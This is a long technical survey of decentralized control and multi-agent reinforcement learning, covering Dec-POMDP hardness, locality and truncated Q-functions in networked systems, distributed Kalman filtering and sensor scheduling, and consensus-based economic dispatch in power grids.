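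*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies the Dec-POMDP, in which agents with partial observations cannot communicate. It proves that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and fewer steps than states. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. In the worst case, any algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time, which means the exponent itself grows exponentially.

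One reason is that a policy can be very long. If an agent makes one yes-or-no observation an hour for a day, its policy needs an action for each of about 34 million possible histories. An agent that sees the state of a system with 1,000 states needs only 24,000 actions, one for each state at each hour.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a game much like the one with colours. The agents have to place tiles on a square grid, and only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The environment chooses two squares at random, one binary digit at a time, and each agent sees only the digits of its own square. At the end, each agent names a tile for its square, and they lose if the two choices could not belong to one consistent tiling. On a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, choosing the two squares takes 40 steps, but each agent's rule has to cover over a million squares.

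The agents in this game have no choices until the last step, so their actions never affect the state. The dynamics make the problem hard by giving each agent a long private history. The description of a one-stage problem lists every possible observation, whereas a short sequential problem can produce exponentially many histories. This kind of worst-case hardness therefore does not come from the long-term effects of actions.

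| Problem, with a known model and finite horizon | What an agent uses when it acts | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | The current state and time | Polynomial time |
| Two agents, one stage | Its own observation | NP-complete |
| Two agents with independent local states that they see exactly | Its own current state and the time | NP-complete |
| One agent that sees part of the state | All its past observations | PSPACE-complete |
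| Two agents that see part of the state | All its own past observations | NEXP-complete |

The third row describes systems in which the agents affect one another only through the reward. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two robots try to meet as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its moves have uncertain results that do not depend on the other's actions. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that in such cases a robot can act optimally using only its current position and the time. Its policy is then short enough to write down and check in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. The problem is also NP-hard, because it includes the one-stage problem, in which each agent moves to a random local state and then makes a single decision.

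Many specific problems are far easier, but accepting a slightly worse policy does not always make a problem easier to solve. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that, for several agents whose combined observations reveal the state, approximating the best policy is as hard in the worst case as finding it.

### What sharing information gains

Agents that immediately share all their observations can act like one central controller, and Yüksel notes that ordinary dynamic programming then applies. For a fixed number of agents, the worst-case complexity falls from NEXP-complete to polynomial time if the combined observations reveal the state, and to PSPACE-complete if they do not. In the tiling game, agents that told each other their squares would only have to choose two tiles that fit those squares, instead of a rule for the whole grid.

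Even a rough message can reduce the cost a lot. In Witsenhausen's problem with σ = 5, suppose agent 1 leaves the state unchanged and sends agent 2 a free five-bit message identifying which of 32 values, spaced one unit apart, is closest to x₀. The cost is then about 0.09, compared with 0.167 for the best rules found without a message. By contrast, in the static example with two generators, exchanging even the exact measurements lowers the cost only from 0.60 to 0.56.

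Agents can have some information in common without exchanging messages. Goldman and Zilberstein's robots could agree in advance to meet at one place if the sun is shining and at another if it is not. This information lets the robots coordinate their actions, but neither can learn from it where the other is.

When agents are penalised for each message, they also have to decide when one is worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein show that exchanging observations is enough for optimal control, so the agents need no richer language. However, allowing communication does not reduce the worst-case complexity in any of the classes they study, because an algorithm must still handle cases in which the penalty for a message outweighs its benefit.

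If agents share only some of their information, they can use the common part to coordinate how they respond to the rest. Yüksel describes a common information approach, in which an imaginary coordinator knows only what all agents know. At each step it gives every agent a rule for choosing an action based on its private information. The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each can make the same calculation. This turns the problem into one with a single decision maker, but its state may be a probability distribution and its actions are whole rules, so it may still be too large to solve.

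The number of short rules depends on how quickly the agents share what they see. Suppose each agent makes one yes-or-no observation per step and has two actions. If the agents share all observations after one step, each has only one private observation, and there are four possible rules for choosing an action from it. With a delay of three steps there are 256 rules, and with a delay of ten steps about 10³⁰⁸. For the line of 30 agents from the averaging examples, the delay between the two ends would be 29 steps.

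## When distant agents can be ignored

In a large network, agents cannot share everything they observe, and no agent could store a Q-function for the whole system. But if agents' influence on each other weakens quickly enough with distance, each agent can learn from a small part of the network, however large the whole is. For example, a traffic light in one suburb affects the queues in another only through a long chain of intersections, and the effect may be negligible by the time it arrives.

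Qu, Wierman and Li turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019). They use the setting with local states, where influence travels one link per step. Each agent's policy depends only on its own state, and its reward depends only on its own state and action. The team's Q-function is the average of N local Q-functions, where Q_i is the expected discounted sum of agent i's rewards. Each Q_i still depends on the states and actions of all the agents, because anything that happens in the network may eventually affect agent i.

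### One hop per step

The exponential decay property limits this dependence. Take two situations in which every agent within k hops of agent i has the same state and action, while agents further away may differ in any way. The property holds if, under every policy the agents might use, the two values of Q_i differ by at most

c·ρ^(k+1),

where c is a constant and ρ is a number below 1.

With discounting, the property always holds with ρ = γ. A change more than k hops away takes at least k + 1 steps to reach agent i, so agent i's expected rewards up to step k are the same with or without the change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after step k add up to at most γ^(k+1)/(1−γ).

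This argument requires each agent's policy to depend only on that agent's own state. If agents also react to others up to m hops away, influence can travel m + 1 hops in a step. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* that the guaranteed rate is then γ^(1/(m+1)). For γ = 0.9 and policies that respond to immediate neighbours, the rate is about 0.95.

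### Without a discount

If the agents maximise their average reward, later steps count as much as earlier ones, and influence has to fade by itself. Suppose that on an endless line, each agent copies its right-hand neighbour's state with probability ρ and otherwise draws a new state at random. It earns 1 whenever its state is 1. After t steps, its state comes from the agent that started t places to the right with probability ρ^t. Changing all the agents beyond k hops from 0 to 1 therefore adds

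ρ^(k+1) + ρ^(k+2) + … = ρ^(k+1)/(1−ρ)

to its expected total reward. If the agents always copy, ρ is 1 and the influence never fades.

Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, prove that the same expression is an upper bound for a large class of networks. Let C_ij be the most that a change in agent j's state can alter the probability of any event concerning agent i's next state. For j = i, the agent's own action may change as well. If the sum of C_ij over j is at most ρ < 1 for every agent i, the decay property holds with rate ρ and c = 1/(1−ρ), for rewards up to 1, because each step multiplies the largest remaining difference between two runs by at most ρ. In the copying example, C_ij is ρ for the right-hand neighbour and zero for all other j, so the bound is exact.

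Discounting improves the rate to γρ. But the condition is demanding. An agent with four neighbours meets it only if their average influence is below one quarter, even if its own state and action have no effect on its next state. The home battery fails the condition even if it affects no other agent, because the choice between selling and waiting decides whether a full battery stays full, which makes C_ii equal to 1.

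### Policies that react less

Qu and colleagues' condition assumes the worst possible action, even if the agents rarely take it. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, published a less cautious one in February 2026. They measure three things separately: how strongly the next states react to the present states when actions are fixed (E^s), how strongly they react to actions (E^a), and how strongly each agent's action probabilities react to states (Π). The matrix

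H = E^s + E^a·Π

then bounds the influence of every agent on every other in one step. Influence fades if the largest absolute eigenvalue of H is below 1.

In one of their examples, agent 2's next state is a copy of agent 1's action. Under a condition that ignores the policy, this counts as the strongest possible influence. But if agent 1's action probabilities change by at most 0.1 when its state changes, agent 1's state can change the probabilities for agent 2's next state by at most 0.1.

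Using the eigenvalue instead of the row sums also helps when influence flows one way. Suppose each of two agents affects its own next state with strength 0.6, and agent 1 also affects agent 2 with strength 0.6. The row sum for agent 2 is 1.2, so the older kind of test fails. But after t steps, agent 1's starting state influences agent 2 by at most t·0.6^t, which is 0.72 after two steps and 0.06 after ten.

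Agents can strengthen the decay by acting more randomly. In a softmax policy, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. If a change of state can alter any score by at most L, it can alter the action probabilities by at most L/(2τ). In a ring of agents where each row of E^s sums to 0.4, each agent's own action has an influence of 0.9, and L is 1, the decay rate is at most 0.4 + 0.45/τ, so τ must exceed 0.75 to keep this bound below 1. At τ = 1.5 the bound is 0.7, but when one of two actions has a score 1 higher than the other, the agent chooses it only 66 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' entropy term had a similar drawback.

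With discounting, the decay rate per hop is γ times the eigenvalue. For γ = 0.99 and an eigenvalue of 0.5, Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that about 7 hops are enough for an error of 0.01, compared with about 458 from the discount alone. Both figures omit constants.

They also analyse a method in which one agent at a time improves its policy. Each update raises the average reward by at least a term that grows with the change in policy, minus an error that shrinks exponentially with k but grows with the number of agents. This bound does not guarantee that the method reaches a stationary point or the optimum. The method also uses a value estimate that in general requires information about the whole network, so agents cannot yet run it locally.

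### Learning from a neighbourhood

If the decay property holds, agent i can replace Q_i with a truncated Q-function, which depends only on the states and actions of agents within k hops. For each combination of these states and actions, the truncated function is a weighted average of Q_i over the possible states and actions of the agents further away. The values being averaged differ by at most c·ρ^(k+1), so the truncated function is within c·ρ^(k+1) of Q_i for any choice of weights.

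Truncation also reduces the number of terms in each agent's policy gradient. To account for its effect on every agent's rewards, agent i would normally sum all N local Q-functions. But the truncated Q-function of an agent more than k hops away does not depend on agent i's action, so its contribution to agent i's gradient averages to zero. Agent i therefore needs only the truncated Q-functions of agents within k hops.

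In the Scalable Actor Critic of 2019, each round works as follows.

1. The system restarts, and the agents run it for T steps with fixed policies.
2. After every step, each agent i updates one entry of its table by temporal differences. It moves the value for the last states and actions within k hops towards r_i plus γ times the value for the new ones.
3. Each agent collects the values that the agents within k hops assign to the states and actions of the run. It multiplies their sum, at each step, by the direction that makes its own action more likely, and adds up the results with discounting.
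4. It changes its policy parameters in the resulting direction, with a step size that shrinks like 1/√m in round m.

The agents communicate with others up to k hops away while they learn, but not afterwards. With k = 0, they never communicate, and each learns only from its own rewards.

In step 2, each agent treats its neighbourhood as if it were the whole system, although the same local situation can lead to different futures depending on agents it does not see. Qu and colleagues prove that if every local combination keeps occurring, the table is within 2cρ^(k+1)/(1−γ)² of the true Q_i after enough steps. The average squared gradient over the rounds then falls to order ρ^(k+1).

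This guarantee concerns a stationary point, which may be far from the best joint policy, as in the two-action trap. The constants are also large. The bound on the remaining squared gradient is 12L²cρ^(k+1)/(1−γ)⁵, where L limits how sharply the action probabilities respond to the parameters. With L = 1 and ρ = γ = 0.9, it falls below 0.1 only when k reaches 176. Reducing the squared gradient to the order of a truncation error ε takes about 1/ε² rounds of about 1/ε² steps each, or 1/ε⁴ in total. The best actor-critic bounds for agents that all see the global state are about 1/ε² steps.

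### How far each agent has to look

Every extra hop improves the approximation but enlarges the table. On a line, 2k + 1 agents are within k hops of a given agent, counting the agent itself. If each has two states and two actions, the table has 4^(2k+1) entries. The error columns below use the average-reward bound ρ^(k+1)/(1−ρ).

| k | Agents within k hops | Table entries | Error bound, ρ = 0.5 | Error bound, ρ = 0.95 |
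|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 0.5 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 | 0.125 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.2 million | 0.031 | 14.7 |

At ρ = 0.5, each extra hop halves the error but makes the table 16 times as large. With k = 3, twenty agents need about 330,000 entries in total, compared with about a trillion in a single table for the whole system. At ρ = 0.95, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100 hops. On a line of 30 agents, k = 29 covers every agent, so truncation doesn't help there.

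Neighbourhoods grow faster in two dimensions. On a square grid, an agent's three-hop neighbourhood contains 25 agents, so its table is larger than the one for the whole line of twenty agents. Larger tables take longer to learn because each local combination occurs less often. With 25 agents and four combinations each, the rarest local combination occurs on average at most once in about 10¹⁵ steps.

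The 2019 paper includes a simulation with eight agents in a line, where only the first can earn a reward. To keep earning it, the others have to pass a favourable state along the line. With range k, only the first k + 1 agents' tables and gradients can depend on that reward, so the rest never improve. The gap to the best policy still shrank exponentially as k rose to 4, after which noise and the larger tables prevented further gains. In a second simulation, 36 wireless users had to avoid sending to the same access point at once. They did better with k = 1 than with k = 0, and only slightly better still with k = 2. Both simulations used γ = 0.7, which gives an effective horizon of 3.3 steps, so distant agents could not have much effect.

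### Cheap to evaluate, hard to optimise

A short range makes a policy easier to evaluate, but not necessarily easier to improve. Qu and colleagues describe a network in which each agent chooses a colour, using a policy that cannot depend on the state, and earns a reward of 1 if its colour differed from all its neighbours'. With three or more colours, deciding whether the average reward can reach 1 is the same NP-hard colouring problem that two agents faced when they could not communicate.

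The 2020 paper uses this example to argue that the decay property cannot hold for average rewards in general. In the example itself, though, a change in one agent's state or action affects only its immediate neighbours, and the effect is gone after two steps. With k = 1, the truncated Q-functions are exact. The problem is still hard because the agents need separate policies that work well together.

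One-stage problems on networks have a similar decay property, which Qu, Wierman and Li compare with their own. If the interactions are weak enough, a distant cost function hardly affects an agent's part of the optimal solution, so the agent can compute that part from nearby costs. In the sequential problem, the property concerns the Q-function of the agents' current policy, so it does not imply that they can find the best policy in a similar way.

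### Linear systems

Linear systems with quadratic costs are an exception, because there distance can limit what the best controller itself needs to know. Consider a made-up row of rooms, so long that its ends do not matter. The deviation x_i of room i from its desired temperature follows

x_i(t+1) = 0.6·x_i(t) + 0.2·x_{i−1}(t) + 0.2·x_{i+1}(t) + u_i(t) + noise,

where u_i is the heating or cooling and the noise has variance 1. The cost per room and step is x_i² + u_i². The best central controller reacts to the deviation in the room itself with a gain of 0.343, to each adjacent room with 0.129, to rooms two doors away with 0.008, and to rooms three doors away with 0.0007. Its average cost is 1.257. If each room's controller keeps only the term for its own temperature, the cost rises by 8 per cent. If it also keeps the terms for the two adjacent rooms, the cost is within 0.03 per cent of the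 optimum.

Shin, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems* that, for a wide class of systems, a controller that ignores everything beyond k hops has an extra cost over the best centralised controller that shrinks exponentially as k grows. They assume that the controls can stabilise the system, that every unstable motion affects the cost, and that the number of agents within k hops grows more slowly than exponentially. But the guarantee applies to a controller calculated from a known model. Agents that search for their gains by small steps may still end up in the wrong piece of the stabilising set.

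### Continuous states

When states are continuous, even a small neighbourhood has infinitely many combinations of states and actions, so a table can't list them all. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with features derived from the dynamics. Suppose the probability density of the next states within k hops can be written as φ·μ, where the vector φ depends on the present states and actions within k + 1 hops, and the vector μ depends on the next states. The expected value of the next state is then φ·w for some vector of weights w. Apart from the error of ignoring distant agents, Q_i equals r_i + γφ·w, so the agent has to learn only w.

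An exact product of this kind rarely exists. If the dynamics are known and the noise is normally distributed, the agents can approximate it with random features, each a scaled cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predicted next states. Ren and colleagues prove that their method approaches a stationary point, up to errors from the limited range, the features and the finite number of samples. They assume the decay property and independent samples from the long-run distribution under each policy. In their simulation of a building with 50 zones, the cost approached that of the optimal controller as the policies responded to zones farther away. The method also learned faster than one that used neural networks as critics.

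In July 2026, Wang and colleagues gave sample bounds for a similar method. For a fixed range and a fixed number of features, the number of samples grows like 1/ε², up to logarithms. Here ε is the amount by which the average squared gradient exceeds a floor set by the range and the features. The gradient allows for limits on the policy parameters. The result again concerns a stationary point, and its assumptions are strong:

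- The agents know the dynamics and rewards of the agents around them.
- They can draw independent samples, each of which requires a restart and a run of about 1/(1−γ) steps on average.
- The features vary enough under every policy to determine the weights.
- Influence fades faster than the network spreads out.

The last condition matters because the number of agents at distance d can grow like (Δ−1)^d, where Δ is the largest number of links any agent has. The total influence of distant agents is guaranteed to shrink only if (Δ−1)·ρ is below 1. This is always true on a line. With three links per agent, ρ must be below one half, so decay at the automatic rate γ is too slow when the effective horizon is two steps or more.

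The range cannot be large either, because the constants in the feature bounds grow exponentially with the number of state variables in a neighbourhood. Adding features reduces the approximation error but makes the weights harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that this added difficulty in estimation is unavoidable for features of bounded size.

### Where distance does not help

Strong coupling and slow mixing both push ρ towards 1. In the discounted case, if the distribution of each agent's own state and action gets closer to its long-run distribution by a factor μ per step, the decay rate is γμ. With γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.5, one more hop roughly halves the bound. With μ = 0.99, halving it takes about 34 more hops. Mixing also depends on the policies, as it did for the shared battery, so a range that is sufficient early in learning may be too short later.

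A dense network has few distant agents to ignore. If every agent affects every other agent directly, a range of one hop covers the whole system, and the table is as large as before. Qu, Wierman and Li leave this case open and expect it to need further assumptions about the structure of the problem.

A shared constraint can make it impossible to ignore other agents, even if they are far apart. Twenty batteries on one street cable may have no other connection, but if the cable limits their total demand, any one of them can use up capacity that the other nineteen need in the same hour. Treating the cable as a separate node, with its temperature as its state, puts every battery two hops from every other, so none of them can be ignored. Sometimes a price can represent the shared limit, so that each battery responds to one number instead of nineteen neighbours.

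## Sensor networks: estimating a quantity and managing the sensors

A hundred battery-powered sensors with short-range radios, scattered over a field, could estimate a fixed quantity, such as the average pollution of the soil. This is a standard case of consensus optimisation. The same sensors could instead track a moving animal for months, which is a sequential problem because the network has to decide at every step which sensors measure, which transmit and which sleep.

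### A fixed quantity

Xiao, Boyd and Lall (2005), in *A Scheme for Robust Distributed Sensor Fusion Based on Average Consensus*, give sensor i a reading y_i = A_i·θ + noise. The vector θ holds the unknown numbers, A_i describes how they affect this sensor, and the noise is normal with covariance Σ_i. The most likely θ minimises the sum of the private costs

f_i(θ) = ½(y_i − A_i·θ)ᵀΣ_i⁻¹(y_i − A_i·θ).

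Because the costs are quadratic, the sensors can find the estimate without gradient steps. Each sensor computes P_i = A_iᵀΣ_i⁻¹A_i and q_i = A_iᵀΣ_i⁻¹y_i. The sensors find the averages P and q by average consensus, and each then solves P·θ = q. Suppose one thermometer reads 18 with a noise variance of 1 and another reads 23 with a variance of 4. Their P_i are 1 and 0.25 and their q_i are 18 and 5.75, so the averages are 0.625 and 11.875. The estimate is 19, which is closer to the more precise reading.

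Xiao and colleagues prove that every sensor reaches the estimate that a centre with all the readings would compute. Links may fail, some permanently, as long as the links that keep coming back connect the whole network. A sensor can use its estimate before the averaging ends, because the early estimates are unbiased. Their simulated network had 50 sensors, 200 links and five unknowns. With five unknowns, each message needs only 20 different numbers, 15 for the symmetric matrix P_i and five for q_i, however many sensors there are. In one simulation, each link worked only a quarter of the time.

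In *Distributed Optimization in Sensor Networks*, Rabbat and Nowak (2004) send a single estimate along a path that visits every sensor, and each sensor adjusts it with a subgradient step on its own cost function. One trip is enough to compute a plain average. With 100 sensors that hold ten readings each, the trip takes about 100 transmissions. Sending all 1,000 readings to a centre takes about 10,000, because each reading crosses about √100 = 10 links. If each sensor averages its own readings first and sends only the average to the centre, the total is about 1,000.

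Other estimates need several trips. With m readings for each of n sensors in a plane, K trips save a factor of about m·√n/K, ignoring constants such as packet size. Rabbat and Nowak tested a loss function that gives less weight to outliers, in simulations where 10 or 50 per cent of the sensors were damaged. The estimate settled after two trips, which saves a factor of about 50. Locating a sound source took 45 trips on average, which saves a factor of about two. The loss function in that problem is not convex, so their convergence theorem does not cover it, but in simulations the estimate came within one unit of the source in a 100 by 100 square.

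A path breaks if one sensor on it fails. Averaging avoids this but uses more messages. On a grid-like network, plain averaging takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of sensors, so 100 sensors need on the order of 10,000 transmissions. Accelerated averaging needs about 1,000, which is no fewer than sending each sensor's own average to a centre. The main advantages of averaging are that it needs no routes, tolerates broken links and gives every sensor the answer.

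### A moving quantity

If the quantity changes over time, the standard method is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate and the variance of its error. At every step, the filter predicts the next value using a known model, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + noise. This usually increases the variance. The filter then corrects the prediction with new readings. In a distributed Kalman filter, each sensor runs its own filter and also moves its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates.

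All four properties behind the consensus guarantees still hold here. At any moment the sensors are estimating the same x, each can compute its own correction, their estimates don't affect how the target moves, and the cost is quadratic. The new difficulty is that the target keeps moving while the sensors exchange messages.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Twenty sensors in a ring all measure a quantity that follows a random walk. Each reading has a noise variance of 1. Every sensor passes on all it knows, and information travels one link per step. The table gives the long-run variance of a sensor's error.

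| Variance of the movement per step | One sensor alone | Ring, one link per step | All readings available at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.557 | 0.048 |

A network of sensors has half the error of a lone sensor when the quantity changes slowly, but only 10 per cent less error when it changes fast, because distant readings are out of date by the time they arrive.

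Sensors can close the gap by exchanging more messages per step. *A Note on Optimal Distributed State Estimation for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Perez Salesa, Aldana-López and Sagüés, 2025) proves that in continuous time every sensor can come as close as desired to the error of the best central filter by adjusting its estimate more strongly towards its neighbours' estimates. This is possible because sensors in continuous time can exchange any number of messages in any interval. With discrete messages, information may need up to N messages to cross the network, and a stronger adjustment requires shorter time steps to remain stable.

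Distributed filters also have to weight the neighbours' estimates, whose errors are correlated because all the sensors observe the same moving target. Olfati-Saber and Shamma, in *Consensus Filters for Sensor Networks and Distributed Sensor Fusion*, avoided the problem by having the sensors track the average of their changing readings. Olfati-Saber's later Kalman consensus filter combines the estimates with weights chosen by a rule of thumb. According to *Learning to Distributedly Estimate under Partially Known Dynamics* (2026), computing the best weights requires the sensors to exchange covariance matrices and invert very large ones, so this filter is still very popular although nobody has proved it optimal.

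*Steady State Distributed Kalman Filter* (Rego, 2026) moves that computation to before the sensors start. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the error variance does not depend on the sensor readings, so a designer who knows the model and the network can calculate fixed weights in advance. The sensors then exchange only their estimates. The calculation converged in all ten of Rego's random test systems, after 36 to 124 iterations, but there is still no proof that it always does.

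### Deciding who measures

The error variance does depend on who measures. Once sensors can sleep to save energy, it becomes part of a state that they control.

For example, two sensors might each have enough energy for one reading in the next two steps. The target follows a random walk with a variance of 1 per step. The noise variance of each reading and the error variance before the first reading are also 1.

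| Schedule | Variance after step 1 | Variance after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measure in step 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Both measure in step 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| One measures in each step | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

A one-stage algorithm would use both sensors immediately, which gives the best result after step 1 and the worst total.

The full problem for N sensors can be written as follows.

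- **State:** the target's position, every sensor's battery level, and the current uncertainty about the target.
- **Actions:** each sensor sleeps, measures or transmits. If it is mobile, it can also move.
- **Transitions:** the target moves by its own rules, and the uncertainty grows until somebody measures. Zhang, Cao and Letaief (2026), in *Decentralized Federated Learning With Energy Harvesting Devices*, use a simple rule for the battery. If it holds b now, its next level is min(B, b − e + u), where B is its capacity, e is the energy used and u is the energy harvested, for example from sunlight. A device cannot use more than b.
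- **Reward:** minus the tracking error, and minus a price for energy if there is one.

Energy can be very scarce. *Probing for Better Age of Information in Energy-Harvesting Random Access Networks* (2026) models a sensor that harvests one unit of energy with probability ξ per round. The sensor needs one unit to reserve the channel and M more to send a packet, so with ξ = 0.1 and M = 4 it can send at most one packet every 50 rounds on average. The state space is also large, since twenty sensors with five battery levels each have about 95 trillion combinations of levels, not counting the target. A central scheduler, as in *Sensor Scheduling for Energy-Efficient Target Tracking in Sensor Networks* (2010), chooses which sensors to activate, and with twenty sensors it has about a million possible choices.

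Of the four properties, only part of one survives:

1. *Every agent holds a copy of the same unknown.* This fails for the schedules. If both sensors in the example adopt the same one, the total is 1.67 or 1.40 instead of 1.10. They can still average their estimates of the target's position or of the team's value function.
2. *Each agent can compute its own gradient from its own data.* This fails because the value of a reading depends on the other sensors. In step 1, a reading lowers the variance by 0.50 if the other sensor sleeps, but by only 0.17 if it measures too.
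3. *The data do not depend on the current guess.* This still holds for the target's movements, but not for the batteries or the readings. A sensor that sleeps learns nothing about what it would have seen. Harvest rates can also change by themselves, and *Age-of-information minimization under energy harvesting and non-stationary environment* (2025) deals with this by learning from a sliding window of recent data.
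4. *The sum of the costs is convex.* This fails. Either sensor can go first, and both orders give 1.10. If each sensor tosses a coin to choose its step, which is halfway between the two orders, the expected total is 1.32.

### Tracking targets with a known model

Early work on this problem studied planning with a model that the sensors already knew. Nair, Varakantham and colleagues (2005), in *Networked Distributed POMDPs*, simulated three to five fixed sensors that scan in different directions for two moving targets. Two neighbouring sensors must scan the same place at the same time to earn a reward of 90 for the first target or 70 for the second. Each sensor that scans an empty place receives a reward of −5, and one that switches off receives 0. Each sensor has a 0.2 probability of missing a target that is present and a 0.1 probability of reporting one that is absent.

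The sensors have no batteries and cannot influence the targets, so their actions affect only their observations and rewards. The difficulty again comes from private histories. With three actions and two possible observations, a sensor has 2,187 possible policies for three steps and about 10³⁰ for six.

In the main algorithm, every sensor computes its best response to its neighbours' policies. In each neighbourhood, only the sensor with the largest gain changes its policy, and the process repeats. Nair and colleagues prove that the team's expected reward rises until no sensor can gain by changing alone. At longer horizons (up to six steps), the algorithm ran about ten times as fast as either a central planner or a version that ignored the network.

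This guarantee does not rule out the trap described earlier for separate policies. If all the sensors are off, none can gain by scanning alone, so the search can stop there with a reward of zero. In the three-sensor version, two neighbours that always scanned for the first target would earn about 61 per step in the long run. A second algorithm finds the global optimum, but it was orders of magnitude slower and was tested only with three and four sensors.

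*Message-Passing Algorithms for Large Structured Decentralized POMDPs* (Kumar and Zilberstein, 2011) added batteries, recharging and an infinite horizon, and simulated up to 20 sensors. Each sensor's policy has a small, fixed memory, and the sensors improve their policies by exchanging messages with neighbours. The resulting policies did much better than random ones and came within 45 per cent of an upper bound, but the bound is loose, so it is unclear how far they were from the best. The paper proves that the team's value is a sum of terms, one per link, but does not guarantee that the method finds the best policies.

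### Learning to monitor a network

In persistent monitoring, mobile sensors visit places whose condition becomes more uncertain the longer they go unobserved. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski and Welikala, 2026) simulates four agents on networks of 50, 100 and 200 places, about a sixth of which are targets. A target's uncertainty rises by 1 per step while no agent is there and falls by 1 while one is. The agents exchange no messages, even during training. Each keeps a map of what it last saw, uses a neural network to predict the uncertainty elsewhere, and learns from its own reward.

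A fixed filter then removes every move to a place where the predicted uncertainty is more than 10 per cent below the highest prediction. If no move is left, the agent goes to the most uncertain place within reach.

| Method | Average total uncertainty | Longest time between visits, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that sees the whole network | 1,128 | 277 |
| Independent learners with the filter | 1,736 | 1,177 |
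| Central learner | 2,357 | 322 |
| Independent learners without the filter | 3,006 | At the limit |
| Random moves | 3,006 | At the limit |

The independent learners had 26 per cent less uncertainty than the central learner, but this is weak evidence that decentralised learning is better. Rogalski and Welikala trained the central learner with only one random seed and the others with three, and the central learner left targets unvisited for much shorter periods. Without the filter, the independent learners did no better than random moves, so the filter seems to matter more than the learned policy. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the simulation, which caps uncertainty at 100 per target. The average over the three networks, with 8, 17 and 32 targets, should therefore not exceed 1,900. The paper does not prove convergence.

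### When messages drain the battery

Limited energy can turn even consensus optimisation into a sequential problem. In the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues on energy harvesting, devices train a common model by taking gradient steps and averaging with neighbours, but every step and every message uses charge. Most terms in their bound on the average squared gradient shrink as training continues, but one does not. For each pair of devices and each round, that term adds 1 if the sender is idle and (m − 1)·a·q if it takes part, where m is the number of devices, a is the mixing weight and q is the probability that the packet is lost.

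To reduce this term, the devices must decide in every round whether to train and how much power to transmit with. These decisions form a multi-agent MDP whose state includes all the batteries. The devices also interfere with one another. For one choice of constants in the paper's formula, a receiver loses 1 per cent of the packets from a single sender, but 10.4 per cent if a second device transmits with equal power. If both devices double their power, the loss falls only to 10.0 per cent, and they use twice the energy.

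The devices improve their policies using only the states of devices up to two links away. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method is asymptotically optimal, in a theory that covers any number of devices. However, the devices must know the statistics of the radio channels and of the harvested energy, so this is again planning. In simulations with real datasets, the method trained more accurate models than the alternatives did.

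*Decentralized Learning Strategies for Estimation Error Minimization with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for a related task, keeping the average estimation error low. Each node observes a changing source, stores samples from other nodes, and decides when to transmit over channels where simultaneous messages collide. In simulations, the learned policies outperformed existing methods, and when the policies were transferred to larger networks, their advantage grew with the number of agents. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that a policy trained on one network works on others with a similar structure, but the argument does not show how close the original policy is to the best one.

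## Smart grids: dispatching one period and running a grid through time

The generators in a power grid must together produce as much electricity as customers use. Economic dispatch is the problem of dividing this total among them at the lowest cost. For a single period, the generators can solve it by agreeing on a single price. Running the grid for a whole day is harder, because what batteries and slow generators do in one hour limits what they can do in the next.

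### One period, one price

Suppose two generators have to supply 250 megawatts (MW) for an hour. Producing P megawatts costs 10P + 0.05P² euros at generator 1 and 20P + 0.1P² euros at generator 2. One more megawatt therefore costs 10 + 0.1P at the first and 20 + 0.2P at the second. If these marginal costs differed, moving some output to the cheaper generator would save money, so at the optimum both equal a common price λ. At that price generator 1 produces 10λ − 100 and generator 2 produces 5λ − 100, which add up to 250 when λ is 30. The outputs are then 200 and 50 MW, and the total cost is 5,250 euros.

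Neither generator needs to know the other's costs. Let generator 1 serve a town that uses 100 MW and generator 2 a town that uses 150 MW. Each keeps its own price λ_i and an estimate m_i of its share of the shortage. In every round, each generator

1. sets λ_i to the average of the two prices plus σ·m_i, where σ is a step size,
2. changes its output to match the new price, and
3. sets m_i to the average of the two estimates minus the increase in its own output.

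The estimates always add up to the true shortage, for the same reason that gradient tracking preserves the mean gradient. With σ = 0.02 and a starting price of 20, total output rises from 100 MW to 115, 144, 157 and 173 MW. The shortage keeps shrinking by about 15 per cent a round until both prices reach 30.

*Distributed Economic Dispatch for Energy Internet Based on Multi-Agent Consensus Control* (2018) proves that a method of this type converges for a microgrid (a small local grid). If the microgrid is connected to a larger grid, its generators' marginal costs approach the larger grid's electricity price. *Robust Distributed Fixed-Time Economic Dispatch under Time-Varying Topology* (2019) gives a method that finds the optimum within a fixed time even if the communication links change, as long as the network stays connected.

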